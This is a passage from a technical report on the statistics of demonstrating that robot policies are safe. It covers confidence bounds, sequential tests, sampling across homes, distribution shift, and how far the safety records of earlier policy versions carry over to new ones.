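The coin toss also sets a minimum number of injuries. If the old policy has injured four people and the new one nobody, the chance of a split this favourable to the new policy when the two are equally safe is one in 16, or 6%, which is too high. With five injuries to none, it is one in 32, or 3%. So with equal hours on each policy, the company can't claim an improvement until the old policy has injured at least five people. If half the fleet runs the old policy, five serious injuries would take about nine years on average, and throughout that time the company would be running a policy it believes is more dangerous.

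A long record for the old policy reduces the number of hours the new policy needs. If the old policy has far more hours than the new one, the uncertainty in the old policy's rate becomes negligible and the requirement falls towards 19.4/L. This holds only if the old hours come from comparable homes and chores.

### Trials in a laboratory

Laboratories usually count trials instead of hours. In each trial, an evaluator sets up a scene, lets the policy attempt a task, and records success or failure. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025), from the Toyota Research Institute and Princeton University, gives the usual number as 10 to 60. The number is small because people have to reset the scene by hand after each trial and large neural networks run slowly.

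If a policy completes N trials without an unsafe action, the 95% upper confidence bound on its probability of acting unsafely in a trial is 1 − 0.05^(1/N). This bound is 26% after 10 such trials, 5.8% after 50 and 4.9% after 60. A policy that drops a knife in 5% of trials would have about an 8% chance of completing 50 trials without dropping it.

If any trials fail, the tester needs the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the failure probability at which k or fewer failures in N trials would occur only 5% of the time. One failure in 50 trials gives a bound of 9.1%, and two give 12.1%. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound in an acceptance test for customers who buy a policy as a sealed program and can't inspect the network. It uses the bound instead of intervals based on the normal approximation, which are unreliable when the failure rate is near zero.

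In the procedure GS and colleagues describe, the customer first sets a maximum acceptable failure probability, then accepts the policy only if the upper bound on its failure probability is no higher. At 95% confidence, meeting a limit of 5% takes 59 trials without a failure, 1% takes 299, and 0.1% takes 2,995. A trial counts as failed if the policy breaks a safety limit or doesn't finish the task, so a policy can't pass by giving up early. This suits a customer who wants a working robot, but someone who wants to know how often the policy acts unsafely also needs a separate count of safety violations, because the combined count includes harmless failures to finish the task.

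Comparing two policies takes many more trials. The laboratory needs about 3,700 trials of each policy to distinguish one that acts unsafely in 1% of trials from one that does so in 0.5%, with 95% confidence and 80% power. At five minutes a trial, including the reset, 7,400 trials would take one robot about 15 working weeks. The usual 10 to 60 trials can show that one policy folds towels much better than another, but they are too few to show which of two policies acts unsafely less often when both rarely do.

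### Stopping early without cheating

An ordinary test requires the evaluator to fix the number of trials in advance, run all of them and test once. Stopping as soon as the answer looks clear, or adding trials after a disappointing result and testing again, raises the chance of a false claim, just as it did for the company with three chances to pass. An evaluator who wants to check results as they come in can use a sequential test. It requires stronger evidence at each check than an ordinary test does, so that the chance of a false claim stays within 5% over the whole test.

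Snyder and colleagues built such a test, called STEP, for comparing two robot policies. Before the first trial, the evaluator chooses the highest acceptable chance of a false claim, say 5%, and the maximum number of trials, say 500 per policy. STEP spreads the 5% evenly over the 500 steps, so the allowed chance of a false claim rises by 0.01 percentage points with each step.

The policies then take turns, and the evaluator records how many times each has succeeded. Before the test, a computer lists every possible pair of totals at each step and works out how likely each pair would be if the policies were equally good. It does this for a range of shared success rates because the true rate is unknown. It then marks as many pairs as it can as showing that the new policy is better, while keeping the total chance of a false verdict within the amount released so far. It marks pairs in favour of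 the old policy in the same way. During the test, the evaluator only has to look up the current totals to see whether to stop or continue.

In thousands of simulated comparisons with known success rates, STEP stayed within the 5% limit. Barnard's test, a standard test for a fixed number of trials, exceeded the limit when repeated after every trial.

They also applied STEP to real robots. A two-armed robot tried to fold a towel 50 times with a policy from early in its training and 50 times with a later version. The early policy succeeded in 56% of the trials and the later one in 92%. With STEP, they could have stopped after 19 to 23 trials per policy, depending on the maximum number chosen beforehand. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests.

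The case most like a safety comparison was a simulation in which two policies tried to stack a cube. One succeeded in 3% of 500 attempts and the other never succeeded. STEP needed 225 trials per policy to distinguish them at 99% confidence, while the best earlier method needed 329. The calculation is the same for failures as for successes, so it would take just as many trials to distinguish a policy that acted unsafely in 3% of trials from one that never did. A developer is more likely to be comparing rates such as 1% and 0.5%, which are closer together and would take more trials to distinguish.

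### Graded scores and rare harm

N-SCORE, the successor to STEP, gets more information from each trial by using graded scores. In *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026), a policy that completes most of a task can score 0.9 and one that never moves scores 0, whereas a yes-or-no record would count both as failures.

N-SCORE works like a series of bets on the new policy. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1. After each pair of trials, the stake is multiplied by

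1 + ξ × (r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ and r₀ are the new and old policies' scores, between 0 and 1, and ξ is the fraction of the stake at risk. If ξ is 0.4 and the new policy scores 0.75 against 0.5, the stake grows by 10%. The method chooses ξ from the results of earlier trials only. When the stake reaches 20, the evaluator stops and declares the new policy better. If it isn't better, the bets are fair at best, and a gambler in a fair game has at most a one in 20 chance of ever turning 1 into 20. This remains true no matter how often the evaluator checks the total, so the chance of a false claim is at most 5%.

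Snyder and colleagues tested N-SCORE on trials from an earlier Toyota Research Institute study, in which robots did tasks such as cutting an apple and setting out breakfast.

| | Fixed number of trials | STEP, yes-or-no results | N-SCORE, graded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robots, five tasks | 500 | 376 | 286 |
| Simulation, five tasks | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |

*Trials of both policies together. Tasks without a verdict count at their full number of trials.*

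In an apple-cutting task, 50 yes-or-no results per policy weren't enough to reach a conclusion with any of the methods, but 29 graded scores were enough with N-SCORE.

The improvement comes from the scores, not the betting. On simulated yes-or-no data, N-SCORE needed 118 trials on average and STEP needed 95. The paper attributes the difference to the caution of betting methods, which usually use less than the permitted 5%. The success rates in those simulations differed by at least 10 percentage points, so neither average applies to rare harm.

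A developer could apply N-SCORE to unsafe actions by scoring each trial 1 if it was safe and 0 if it wasn't. The stake then changes only when one policy acts unsafely and the other doesn't, which happens in about 1.5% of pairs if the probabilities of an unsafe action are 1% and 0.5%. This loses the large savings that graded scores provide. Even if the evaluator knew the best value of ξ from the start, the stake would take roughly 3,600 trials per policy on average to reach 20, compared with 3,700 for the fixed test. However, N-SCORE would eventually detect the improvement every time, while the fixed test misses it one time in five.

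The developer could instead grade the harm, for instance by scoring each trial on its highest contact force, but this saves trials only when the claim is about the graded quantity itself. N-SCORE would then compare average forces, and a policy with a lower average can be dangerous more often. Suppose the old policy presses with 20 newtons in 99% of trials and 140 newtons in the other 1%, for an average of 21.2. The new policy presses with 15 newtons in 98% of trials and 140 in 2%, for an average of 17.5. N-SCORE would correctly show that the new policy is gentler on average, even though it reaches the dangerous force twice as often.

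### Watching a fleet while it works

Sequential tests also work for fleet hours, and when the benchmark is known, the arithmetic can be done by hand. The company starts with a score of 1. The score grows by 65% for every 1/L hours without an injury and halves with each injury. It measures how many times more likely the record is if the injury rate has halved than if it is unchanged. The company claims an improvement if the score reaches 20 and gives up if it falls below one quarter. The statistician Abraham Wald developed this kind of test in the 1940s.

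With these thresholds, a policy no better than the benchmark passes 4% of the time, and a policy with half the benchmark's rate passes 81% of the time. For the better policy, a decision takes about 13.8/L hours on average, compared with 19.4/L for the fixed test. This reduces the average wait from 65 days to 46 for minor injuries, and from 18 years to under 13 for serious injuries. If the new policy is no better than the benchmark, a decision takes about 7.5/L hours on average.

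If nobody gets hurt, the score takes 6.0/L hours to reach 20, twice as long as the rule of three requires. An unlucky sequence of injuries can also keep the test going past 19.4/L hours. The average saving of nearly a third is useful, but too small to make a comparison of serious injuries practical for a fleet of 1,000 robots.

### Testing several events

A company that tests several kinds of event together, such as minor injuries and broken objects, can keep the result valid by dividing the 5% chance of error among them before the test. Snyder and colleagues did this when they compared two policies on three simulated tasks, allowing a 1% chance of error on each for a total of no more than 3%. A company with five kinds of event would test each at 99% confidence, which raises the hours needed to show a halved rate from 19.4/L to about 32/L.

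If a company notices in its logs that spills have become rarer, it can't test that hypothesis on the same hours of operation, but it can test it on new ones.

### When the test finds no difference

Developers can also misread a test that fails to find an improvement. Snyder and colleagues had two policies each try 100 times to put a toy carrot on a plate. One succeeded in 68% of trials and the other in 76%, and none of the sequential tests found a significant difference. The researchers warn against concluding that the policies are equally good. If those were the true success rates, an evaluator would need to allow for about 500 trials per policy to tell the policies apart reliably.

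This mistake is more dangerous for rare injuries. Suppose the company runs each policy on half its fleet for a year and counts serious injuries. The old policy would cause about 0.55 on average. If the new policy doubled the rate instead of halving it, it would cause about 1.1, and the comparison would have less than a 1% chance of detecting the increase. The company could release a policy that causes serious injuries twice as often and truthfully report that it found no significant difference.

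To claim that a new policy is as safe as the old one, the company has to decide how much worse would be unacceptable and then rule that out. This is the non-inferiority test that Kalra and Paddock mention. Suppose the company wants to rule out an increase of 50% or more over a known benchmark. If the two policies are equally safe, the exact test needs about 32/L hours, or 29 years for serious injuries, which is longer than it takes to prove a halved rate. If the new policy halves the rate, ruling out a 50% increase takes only 6.1/L hours, or 20 days for minor injuries and 5.6 years for serious ones.

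## Sampling enough different homes and workplaces

The calculations so far count every hour as new evidence, but a thousand hours in one flat mostly repeat the same kitchen, the same two adults and the same rug. Spreading those hours over a hundred homes, ten in each, would expose the robot to a hundred kitchens, including some with a dog in the way.

Statisticians call this clustering: observations from the same home resemble each other more than observations from different homes. The design effect measures how much evidence is lost as a result. It is

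1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of observations per home and r is the correlation between observations in the same home. Dividing the total number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. If r is 0, nothing is lost. If r is 1, every hour in a home repeats the first, and the whole home counts as one observation.

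Suppose r is 0.01. Running the robot for 1,000 hours in one home gives a design effect of 10.99 and an effective sample size of 91 hours. Spreading the same 1,000 hours evenly over 100 homes lowers the design effect to 1.09 and raises the effective sample size to 917 hours. As the hours per home increase, the effective sample size approaches the number of homes divided by r, so data from 100 homes can never be equivalent to more than 10,000 independent hours.

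For rare events, r is roughly the amount by which an event in one hour raises the probability of an event in another hour in the same home, so ordinary differences between homes hardly matter. If half the homes had no minor injuries and the other half had one per 10,000 hours, r would be 0.00005, and the design effect at 1,000 hours per home would be 1.05. Clustering becomes a serious problem when a few homes account for most of the events.

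### A hundred homes without an event

If a company picks 100 homes at random and runs its policy for 1,000 hours in each without an event, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 events per 100,000 hours.

The same rule applies to the number of homes. After 100 homes without an event, up to 3% of all homes could still have a layout or an occupant that triggers an event every 100 hours. An event would almost certainly occur in such a home within 1,000 hours of operation. But if 3% of homes are like this, a random sample of 100 has a 5% chance of including none of them. The average rate over all homes would be 3% of 1 per 100 hours, or 30 per 100,000 hours, which is ten times the simple bound.

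The design effect gives nearly the same answer. In this scenario, an event in one hour means the home is dangerous, so the probability of an event in any other hour there is 1% rather than the average 0.03%. That makes r about 0.0097 and the design effect 10.7. The 100,000 hours are therefore equivalent to about 9,300 independent hours, and 3 divided by 9,300 is about 32 per 100,000.

Running the robots for ten times as long in the same 100 homes would lower the simple bound to 0.3 per 100,000 hours but leave the other figure at 30. Spreading the original hours over more homes would lower that second figure.

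| How the company divides 100,000 clean hours | Bound if all hours are independent | Bound if some homes have an event every 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 home, 100,000 hours | 3.0 | 950 |
| 10 homes, 10,000 hours each | 3.0 | 259 |
| 100 homes, 1,000 hours each | 3.0 | 30 |
| 1,000 homes, 100 hours each | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| 10,000 homes, 10 hours each | 3.0 | 3.1 |

*Events per 100,000 hours, at 95% confidence.*

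With more than a few dozen homes, the last column is close to

(3/k) × h / (1 − e^(−hT))

where k is the number of homes, T the clean hours in each, and h the event rate in the dangerous homes. The other homes are assumed to have no events at all. When T is short, this reduces to the rule of three. When T is long, it settles at 3h/k, and only more homes can lower it.

In the running example, 1,000 robots run for 2.7 years without a serious injury, which by the rule of three shows that the rate is below one per million hours. But if a few homes could be dangerous enough to cause a serious injury every 1,000 hours, the same record shows only that the rate is below 3.1 per million hours. More years in the same 1,000 homes would barely lower that bound.

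A clean record gives no estimate of h or r because it contains no events to compare, but minor injuries can provide a clue. The new policy should cause about 55 minor injuries in the fleet's first year. If they were spread randomly across the 1,000 homes, only one or two homes would have multiple injuries. If ten homes did, the company would know that the risk is concentrated and could look for what those homes have in common.

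To compare two policies, the company can run both in every home, alternating weekly. A dangerous staircase then affects both policies' results, so differences between homes largely cancel out. Clustering still matters if the new policy is better in some homes and worse in others.

### Homes that differ from the test homes

These bounds assume that the company chose its test homes at random from all the homes where it will sell robots. In practice, test homes usually belong to employees, volunteers or early buyers, and may have fewer toddlers, pets, stairs and frail residents than the homes of later customers. A toddler may grab the robot's arm from below its cameras' view, and a cat may lie down behind its wheels. A robot that tips over at the top of the stairs can hit somebody at the bottom, and a nudge that a healthy adult would ignore can break a frail person's hip.

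Test methods from industry leave out the same people. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) points out that these methods assume healthy working adults who have been told about the risks. For example, the standard for driverless industrial trucks uses two cylinders to test whether a truck detects people. One represents a person standing and the other a person lying down, but neither represents someone crawling.

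Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a policy was tested and those in which people use it. A company can correct for part of it with stratified sampling. It divides the target homes into kinds, picks homes at random within each kind, and measures an event rate for each kind. It then reweights the results by multiplying each rate by that kind's share of the hours robots will work in the target homes and adding up the products.

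Suppose homes with toddlers provide 10% of the fleet's hours but will provide 30% once the robot goes on general sale. The fleet's minor injuries might look like this:

| Minor injuries per 100,000 hours | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Homes without toddlers | 8 | 2 |
| Homes with toddlers | 28 | 32 |
| Fleet average (10% of hours with toddlers) | 10 | 5 |
| Target average (30% of hours with toddlers) | 14 | 11 |

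The company could truthfully report that its new policy has halved the fleet's injury rate, even though the reduction would be only 21% in the target homes and families with toddlers would be slightly worse off.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise because it puts a large weight on a small sample. The fleet spends about 110,000 hours a year in homes with toddlers. In that time, the old policy would cause about 31 minor injuries and the new one about 35, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The company can get a more precise estimate by recruiting a larger share of homes with toddlers than the fleet has, and correcting for this in the weights.

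The method also depends on the company knowing which differences matter. It can survey customers about children and stairs, but nobody will think to ask whether a lamp cord runs through the handle of a pitcher. And if the fleet has never been in a home with a frail resident, the company has no rate to weight for such homes. Leaving them out of the calculation amounts to assuming that they are as safe as the average of the others.

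### A worst-case bound

Engineers who test nuclear safety systems have a similar problem. Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has computers that shut down its reactor in an emergency. Before anyone relied on them, testers put them through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000. The usual calculation requires the mix of emergencies in the test to match the mix in operation. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked out what a tester can claim when the two differ.

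The same argument applies to homes. For each kind of home, let p be its share of future operating hours, t the number of test hours, all without an event, and q the unknown event rate per hour. The probability of seeing no events in the whole test is e raised to minus the sum of q × t over all kinds of home. The true rates are compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, if this probability is at least 5%. The sum of q × t, which is the expected number of events in the test, can therefore be at most 3.0.

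The overall rate in operation is the sum of p × q. To find the highest value it could have, assign all three hidden events to the kind of home where they raise this sum most, which is the one with the largest p/t. The bound is then

3.0 × the largest p/t

If the test hours match the future mix, p/t is the same for every kind and the formula gives the rule of three again.

The bound is very sensitive to how often rarely tested kinds occur in operation. In a numerical example by Bishop and Povyakalo, a system passes 3,000 tests covering five kinds of emergency, but only six of the tests are of the rarest kind. If that kind is just as rare in operation, the upper bound on the failure probability is 0.001. If its share of emergencies rises from 0.2% to 10.2%, the bound rises to 0.040. Adding 300 tests of that kind (10% more testing) would lower the worst case to 0.0022. Adding 300 tests of every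 kind would keep the bound at 0.001 even if the share of any one kind were ten percentage points higher than expected.

In the running example, suppose the fleet has completed 3 million hours without a serious injury, mostly in easy homes.

| Kind of home | Share of future hours | Clean test hours | 3.0 × p/t, per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults only | 55% | 2,100,000 | 0.8 |
| Pets | 30% | 780,000 | 1.2 |
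| Toddlers | 10% | 90,000 | 3.3 |
| Frail residents | 5% | 30,000 | 5.0 |

*A home that fits several rows counts only in the lowest one.*

The company can claim a rate below 5 per million hours, five times the figure it would get by ignoring the mix of homes. Another 450,000 hours, only 15% more testing, would lower the bound to one per million if the company spent 120,000 of them in homes with pets, 210,000 in homes with toddlers and 120,000 in homes with frail residents. If all the extra hours were in adults-only homes, the bound would stay at 5 per million.

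This method still treats hours within each kind as independent. The 30,000 hours with frail residents might come from only 27 homes, so clustering is still a problem in the most important row of the table.

For a kind of home with no test hours, p/t is infinite, so the company has to assume a worst-case rate. Suppose that 5% of target homes are of an untested kind, where the rate could be as high as 1 event per 100 hours. The untested homes could then contribute 50 events per 100,000 hours of operation across all target homes. If the company has 100,000 clean hours in the other 95%, those homes contribute at most 2.9, so about 95% of the worst-case total comes from the untested homes. More testing in the familiar homes cannot bring that total below 50.

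A small test in the missing homes would help far more. If the company ran the policy in 50 of them for 100 hours each without an event, the missing homes' possible contribution would fall from 50 to 4.6 events per 100,000 hours. The same 5,000 hours in only five homes would lower it to 23.

### How much performance changes in new homes

Whether this matters in practice depends on how much robots' behavior varies between homes. Direct evidence about harm is scarce, but researchers have measured robots' success at tasks in unfamiliar homes.

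*HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated homes in which an AI model controls a robot and household devices by choosing from a list of skills. In a typical task, a smoke alarm goes off and the model has to find out whether the cause is a fire, a faulty sensor or somebody cooking. The main experiments used one hand-designed house. The researchers then tested one model, Gemma 4 31B, in ten more homes based on real Swiss floor plans, with one attempt at each of 174 combinations of home and task. A scripted program with full knowledge of the simulation had completed all 174, so every task was possible.

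Gemma succeeded in 42.0% of them, compared with the 60.3% predicted from its results in the main house, weighted to the same mix of tasks. Its success rate in the best of the ten homes was 53%, and the spread among the homes was no wider than chance would produce, so one or two odd homes can't explain the drop. The ten may even have been unusually suitable for the robot, since it could attempt 19 or 20 of the 20 tasks in each, compared with a median of 15 across the whole collection.

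HomeLoop also records forbidden interventions, such as calling the fire brigade for a faulty sensor, which are closer to unsafe actions than ordinary failures are. Gemma made none in 40 runs in the main house, which would give an upper bound of 7.2% if the runs were treated as independent. In the new homes, it made a forbidden intervention in 15 of 174 runs, or 8.6%. When a resident's cooking set off the alarm, Gemma left the stove on in both main-house runs but switched it off in seven of the eight new homes where the researchers ran this task. Because the simulator simplifies movement, these are errors of judgment, and the results don't show how often a real robot would make physical mistakes such as dropping a pan.

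Real-world tests have used far fewer homes. In *π0.5* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence describes a policy trained partly on about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in about 100 homes. The company tested it in three homes outside the training data, with ten trials of each task, such as putting dishes in the sink, and reports consistent success. But a policy that works perfectly in three randomly chosen homes could still fail in up to 63% of all homes, at 95% confidence.

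The company also varied the number of training locations from 3 to 104 while keeping the amount of data the same, and tested the resulting policies in mock homes. Performance generally improved with more locations, and the policy trained in 104 locations performed about as well as one trained on data from the test homes themselves. This suggests that training in varied locations can close much of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar homes for ordinary tasks. A developer could run the same experiment but count unsafe actions, which would directly measure how unfamiliar homes affect safety.

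A later policy, described in *π0.7* (2026), followed 14 sequences of instructions in four unfamiliar kitchens and two unfamiliar bedrooms, with a high success rate overall. The paper also reports success rates above 90% for many familiar tasks and 60–80% for unfamiliar tasks or combinations of task and robot, but those figures don't measure performance in new homes. Physical Intelligence trained π0.7 on recordings of earlier policies being tested, but left out the recordings from its tests of generalization. A robot company that retrains on data from its customers' homes needs a similar rule, because tests in a home can't show how the policy behaves somewhere new once that home's recordings are in the training data.

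The newest and largest test, *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered many more places. It compared eight AI systems at 124 real sites, including homes, offices, parks and factories, between 17 September and 28 October 2026. Local evaluators invented tasks using whatever objects were at hand and ran two systems on each, for a total of 5,699 comparisons. No system succeeded in more than 13% of its attempts in any category of task. The success rate was 30.7% on the easiest tasks and 0.4% on the hardest.

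All these studies measure task success, which can change without any change in harm. A robot that fails a task because it can't grasp a knife hurts nobody, and learning to grasp it would let the robot carry the knife past a child. We therefore can't infer how much injuries would change from a fall in success from 60% to 42%. The fall does show that results from one home can poorly predict behaviour in the next, and a developer would need separate evidence to argue that safety is an exception.

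### Workplaces

An employer can reduce the amount of evidence it needs by controlling where the robot works and who comes near it, for example by fixing the position of shelves, marking out lanes, training staff and keeping visitors out. In Bishop and Povyakalo's formula, a company can lower p/t either by testing more in a difficult setting or by rarely operating the robot there. A warehouse that bans children from the floor cuts the share of hours the robot spends near them almost to zero, without any testing.

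Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence*, make a similar point about autonomous vehicles. Those with limited, well-understood tasks in protected places, such as a self-moving crane in a factory or a heavy truck in an open mine, are easier to develop and assess. But they may still have to meet extreme safety requirements, for instance if they carry dangerous material through a chemical plant.

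If a company only wants to show that its robots are safe in one warehouse, hours in that warehouse are the right sample, and differences between warehouses don't matter. That claim holds as long as the layout, staff and work stay much the same. A company that wants to sell to a hundred warehouses has to test in a sample of them, as it would with homes.

Developers can also train a policy for the place where it will work. In another part of RoboColosseum, the researchers gave each policy 100 demonstrations of each task, recorded at the test site with the same robot. One policy, π0.5, then succeeded in 84% of trials on a single-armed robot and 93.6% on a two-armed one. The tasks differed from those in the 124-site comparison, so the results aren't directly comparable. Training on site didn't always work. No policy completed any task on a humanoid robot, and the evaluators stopped two series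 of trials early for safety, one after a single attempt.

Workplaces that are open to the public lose much of this advantage. Memmesheimer and colleagues evaluated robots in a park, a pedestrian underpass and a public library, where children and elderly people may come close without knowing the risks. For sampling, a library is more like a home than like a fenced-off part of a factory.

Household robot companies can impose restrictions too, such as refusing to sell to families with toddlers or stopping the robot's arms when a child is in view. But customers may later have a baby or have grandchildren visit, so a sales restriction removes a kind of home from the calculation only if the company can also detect when a customer's home has changed.

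### Choosing between more homes and more hours

To plan a test, a company needs two numbers: L, the event rate limit it wants to meet, and h, the highest event rate it considers plausible in a single home. A test with no events must include at least 3 × h/L homes to show that the limit is met, however long the robots stay in each. If the robots spend 1/h hours in each home, which is the average time to an event in a home with rate h, the test needs about 4.7 × h/L homes.

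If the limit for minor injuries is 1 per 10,000 hours and the rate in the worst home is 1 per 100 hours, the ratio is 100. The company then needs to test the robot in about 475 homes for 100 hours each, or 47,500 hours in total, compared with 30,000 by the rule of three. If recruiting homes is expensive, the company could use about 315 homes for 300 hours each, which doubles the total hours. Testing for more than 300 hours per home would reduce the number of homes needed by almost nothing, because a dangerous home would already have had a 95% chance of producing an injury. If recruiting homes is cheap, the company could use about 3,150 homes for ten hours each, which lowers the total to 31,500 hours.

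The company should sample each kind of home at least in proportion to its expected share of the market, and more heavily if that share is uncertain or that kind of home is likely to be dangerous. A kind that makes up 5% of the market would account for at least 24 of the 475 homes.

If the limit for serious injuries is one per million hours and the rate in the worst home is one per 1,000 hours, the ratio is 1,000. The company would need about 4,700 homes, nearly five times as many as are in its fleet, each with 1,000 hours of operation without a serious injury. At three hours a day, each home would take 11 months to reach 1,000 hours.

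## What earlier versions and prior knowledge can contribute

A company that releases a retrained policy every month would replace it about ten times during the 11 months each home takes to reach 1,000 hours. Most of its operating record would cover versions it no longer uses, rather than the one it wants to make a claim about.

An earlier version's safety record doesn't automatically apply to a new version. Training a robot to grip wet plates more firmly may also make it grip a child's hand more firmly, and no one could learn this from the earlier version's record.

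### Counting the old hours

Suppose one version of the policy works for 50,000 hours without a minor injury. The company retrains it, and the new version works for 10,000 hours, also without a minor injury. The company can count only the new hours, pool all the hours as if the two versions were the same, or count each old hour as a fraction of a new one.

| How the company counts the 50,000 old hours | Total hours counted | Upper bound, minor injuries per 10,000 hours | Chance of a false claim if the old version was harmless |
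|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 10,000 | 3.0 | 5% |
| At one fifth | 20,000 | 1.5 | 22% |
| In full | 60,000 | 0.5 | 61% |

The last column shows what can go wrong. If the old version's true injury rate was zero, its clean record was certain and provides no information about the new version. A new version that causes 0.5 injuries per 10,000 hours then has a 61% chance of completing its own 10,000 hours without an injury, in which case the company would wrongly claim a rate below 0.5.

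A discount is valid if the company can limit how much worse the update made things. Suppose the new version's rate is λ, and this is at most k times the old version's rate. The old rate is then at least λ/k, so the expected number of injuries in both records together is at least

λ × (10,000 + 50,000/k)

If the record contains no injuries, the rule of three rules out, with 95% confidence, any injury rate at which more than three would have been expected. Counting each old hour as one fifth of a new hour therefore gives a valid 95% upper bound on the updated policy's injury rate, provided the update raised that rate no more than fivefold. To show that the policy meets the insurer's limit of one minor injury per 10,000 hours, the company would have to count each old hour as 40% of a new one, so it would need to rule out an increase of more than 2.5-fold.

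For minor injuries, it would be easier to start again, because the fleet needs only another week to bring the new version to 30,000 hours. For serious injuries, starting again takes 2.7 years each time, so the old hours matter much more.

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) report in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, accepts past use as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. They consider this too strict, because small changes rarely make a system much less reliable, although they can. This is less clear for neural networks, where a small change to the training data may cause a large change in behaviour. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) suggests sorting updates by their likely effects. Minor updates may need only targeted tests, while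 changes to core behaviour or to the robot's body may require a new evaluation of the whole system.

Discounts also compound. If every update cuts the value of all earlier hours to one fifth, hours from two versions back count for one twenty-fifth. With monthly updates, each version gets about 91,000 hours, and the discounted total can never exceed 114,000 hours, less than six weeks of fleet time, however long the company operates. To accumulate the 3.0 million hours it needs for serious injuries, the company would have to keep 97% of the value of its old hours at every update. This would assume that no update raises the rate of serious injuries by more than about 3%, an increase too small for the company ever to detect with this fleet.

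### What could justify a discount

The most direct evidence comes from regression tests, in which the developer tests the new version in situations that earlier versions handled safely. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that an overall improvement can hide failures in cases that the previous version solved. It recommends running the same tests on each generation and again after hardware changes, such as a new gripper. But these tests cover only situations someone thought to include. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) warns that nobody can test an updated system in all conditions, so critical failures may go undetected.

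Choosing which tests to repeat is harder for a learned policy than for ordinary software, where engineers can see which lines of code changed. Engineers have studied test selection for thirty years, but *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) reports no earlier software-testing research on systems that combine several separately updated learned modules.

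Regression tests also lose value if the company keeps retraining until a version passes them. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) says developers who reuse test feedback in this way need fresh evidence or a statistical correction, and should keep separate records of tests used for improvement and tests reserved for assessment. Fleet tests have a similar problem when there are many versions. If twelve monthly versions were all exactly at the limit and the company tested each at 95% confidence, it would have a 46% chance of wrongly accepting at least one. To keep that chance at 5% across the year, it would need about 55,000 clean hours per version instead of 30,000.

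A safety layer that stays the same through every update could also reduce the amount of new operating experience each version needs. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, consider autonomous vehicles with a simple safety system, separate from the learned software, that can stop the vehicle. Such a system might keep the overall failure rate low and roughly constant while the learned part changes. They call this only a first approximation, because an update also changes which failures the safety system has to catch. If a robot's force limiter stops 99 out of 100 dangerous squeezes and a new policy attempts ten times as many, injuries from squeezing will rise tenfold even though the limiter works as well as before. The limiter also doesn't prevent other kinds of injury, such as burns from a dropped pan of hot soup.

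The company could instead point to its record of past updates. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a much-cited paper on how far anyone can show that critical software is safe, give a formula for judging a development method by its past successes. Starting from ignorance about the method, after n successes in n attempts, the expected probability that the next attempt succeeds is

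(n + 1)/(n + 2)

After a year of monthly updates that did no harm, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 13/14, or 93%, that the next update will also be harmless. Reaching 99% would take 98 harmless updates, or more than eight years. The company would also have to know that each update was harmless, and for serious injuries it can't know that without the long tests it is trying to avoid.

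### Extrapolating from a trend

A company whose robots have had a lower injury rate with each version might extend the trend to estimate the latest version's rate. Engineers call this reliability growth modelling. Butler and Finelli (1991) examined in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* whether it could show that aircraft software achieves the extremely low failure rates it needs.

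The two NASA researchers first calculated how long direct testing would take. A system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies running continuously, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. They then fitted a growth trend to data from an experiment in which programmers repeatedly tested and repaired a program. Over six versions, its failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 17 repairs, but finding the last fault alone would take about 22 billion test inputs. Running them would take 42 years even at a thousand times the program's normal operating speed.

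Littlewood and Strigini explain that removing faults brings smaller and smaller improvements, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much harm that fault could do. They see no way to become confident in a repair except to run the repaired system for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

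Both papers dealt mainly with rates around one failure per billion hours. A limit of one serious injury per million hours takes a thousandth as many hours to test, and a household robot company can run far more copies than an aircraft maker can, so direct testing is slow but not hopeless. However, a falling injury rate across versions still can't show that the latest update is safe.

### What a clean record predicts

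Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics, in which the unknown rate λ has a probability distribution. The tester starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each rate is before the test, and updates it with the results to get a posterior.

To represent near-ignorance, they treat every possible rate as equally plausible. If the rate is λ, the probability of T clean hours is e^(−λT). Multiplying this by the flat prior and scaling the result so that the total probability is 1 gives the posterior density

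T × e^(−λT)

The probability of S further clean hours is e^(−λS) for any given rate. Averaging over the posterior gives

∫ e^(−λS) × T × e^(−λT) dλ = T/(T + S)

with the integral running from zero to infinity. After 10,000 clean hours, the new version therefore has a 50% chance of completing another 10,000. For a 95% chance of S further clean hours, T has to be 19 times S. The company would need 19 years without a serious injury to be 95% sure of one more.

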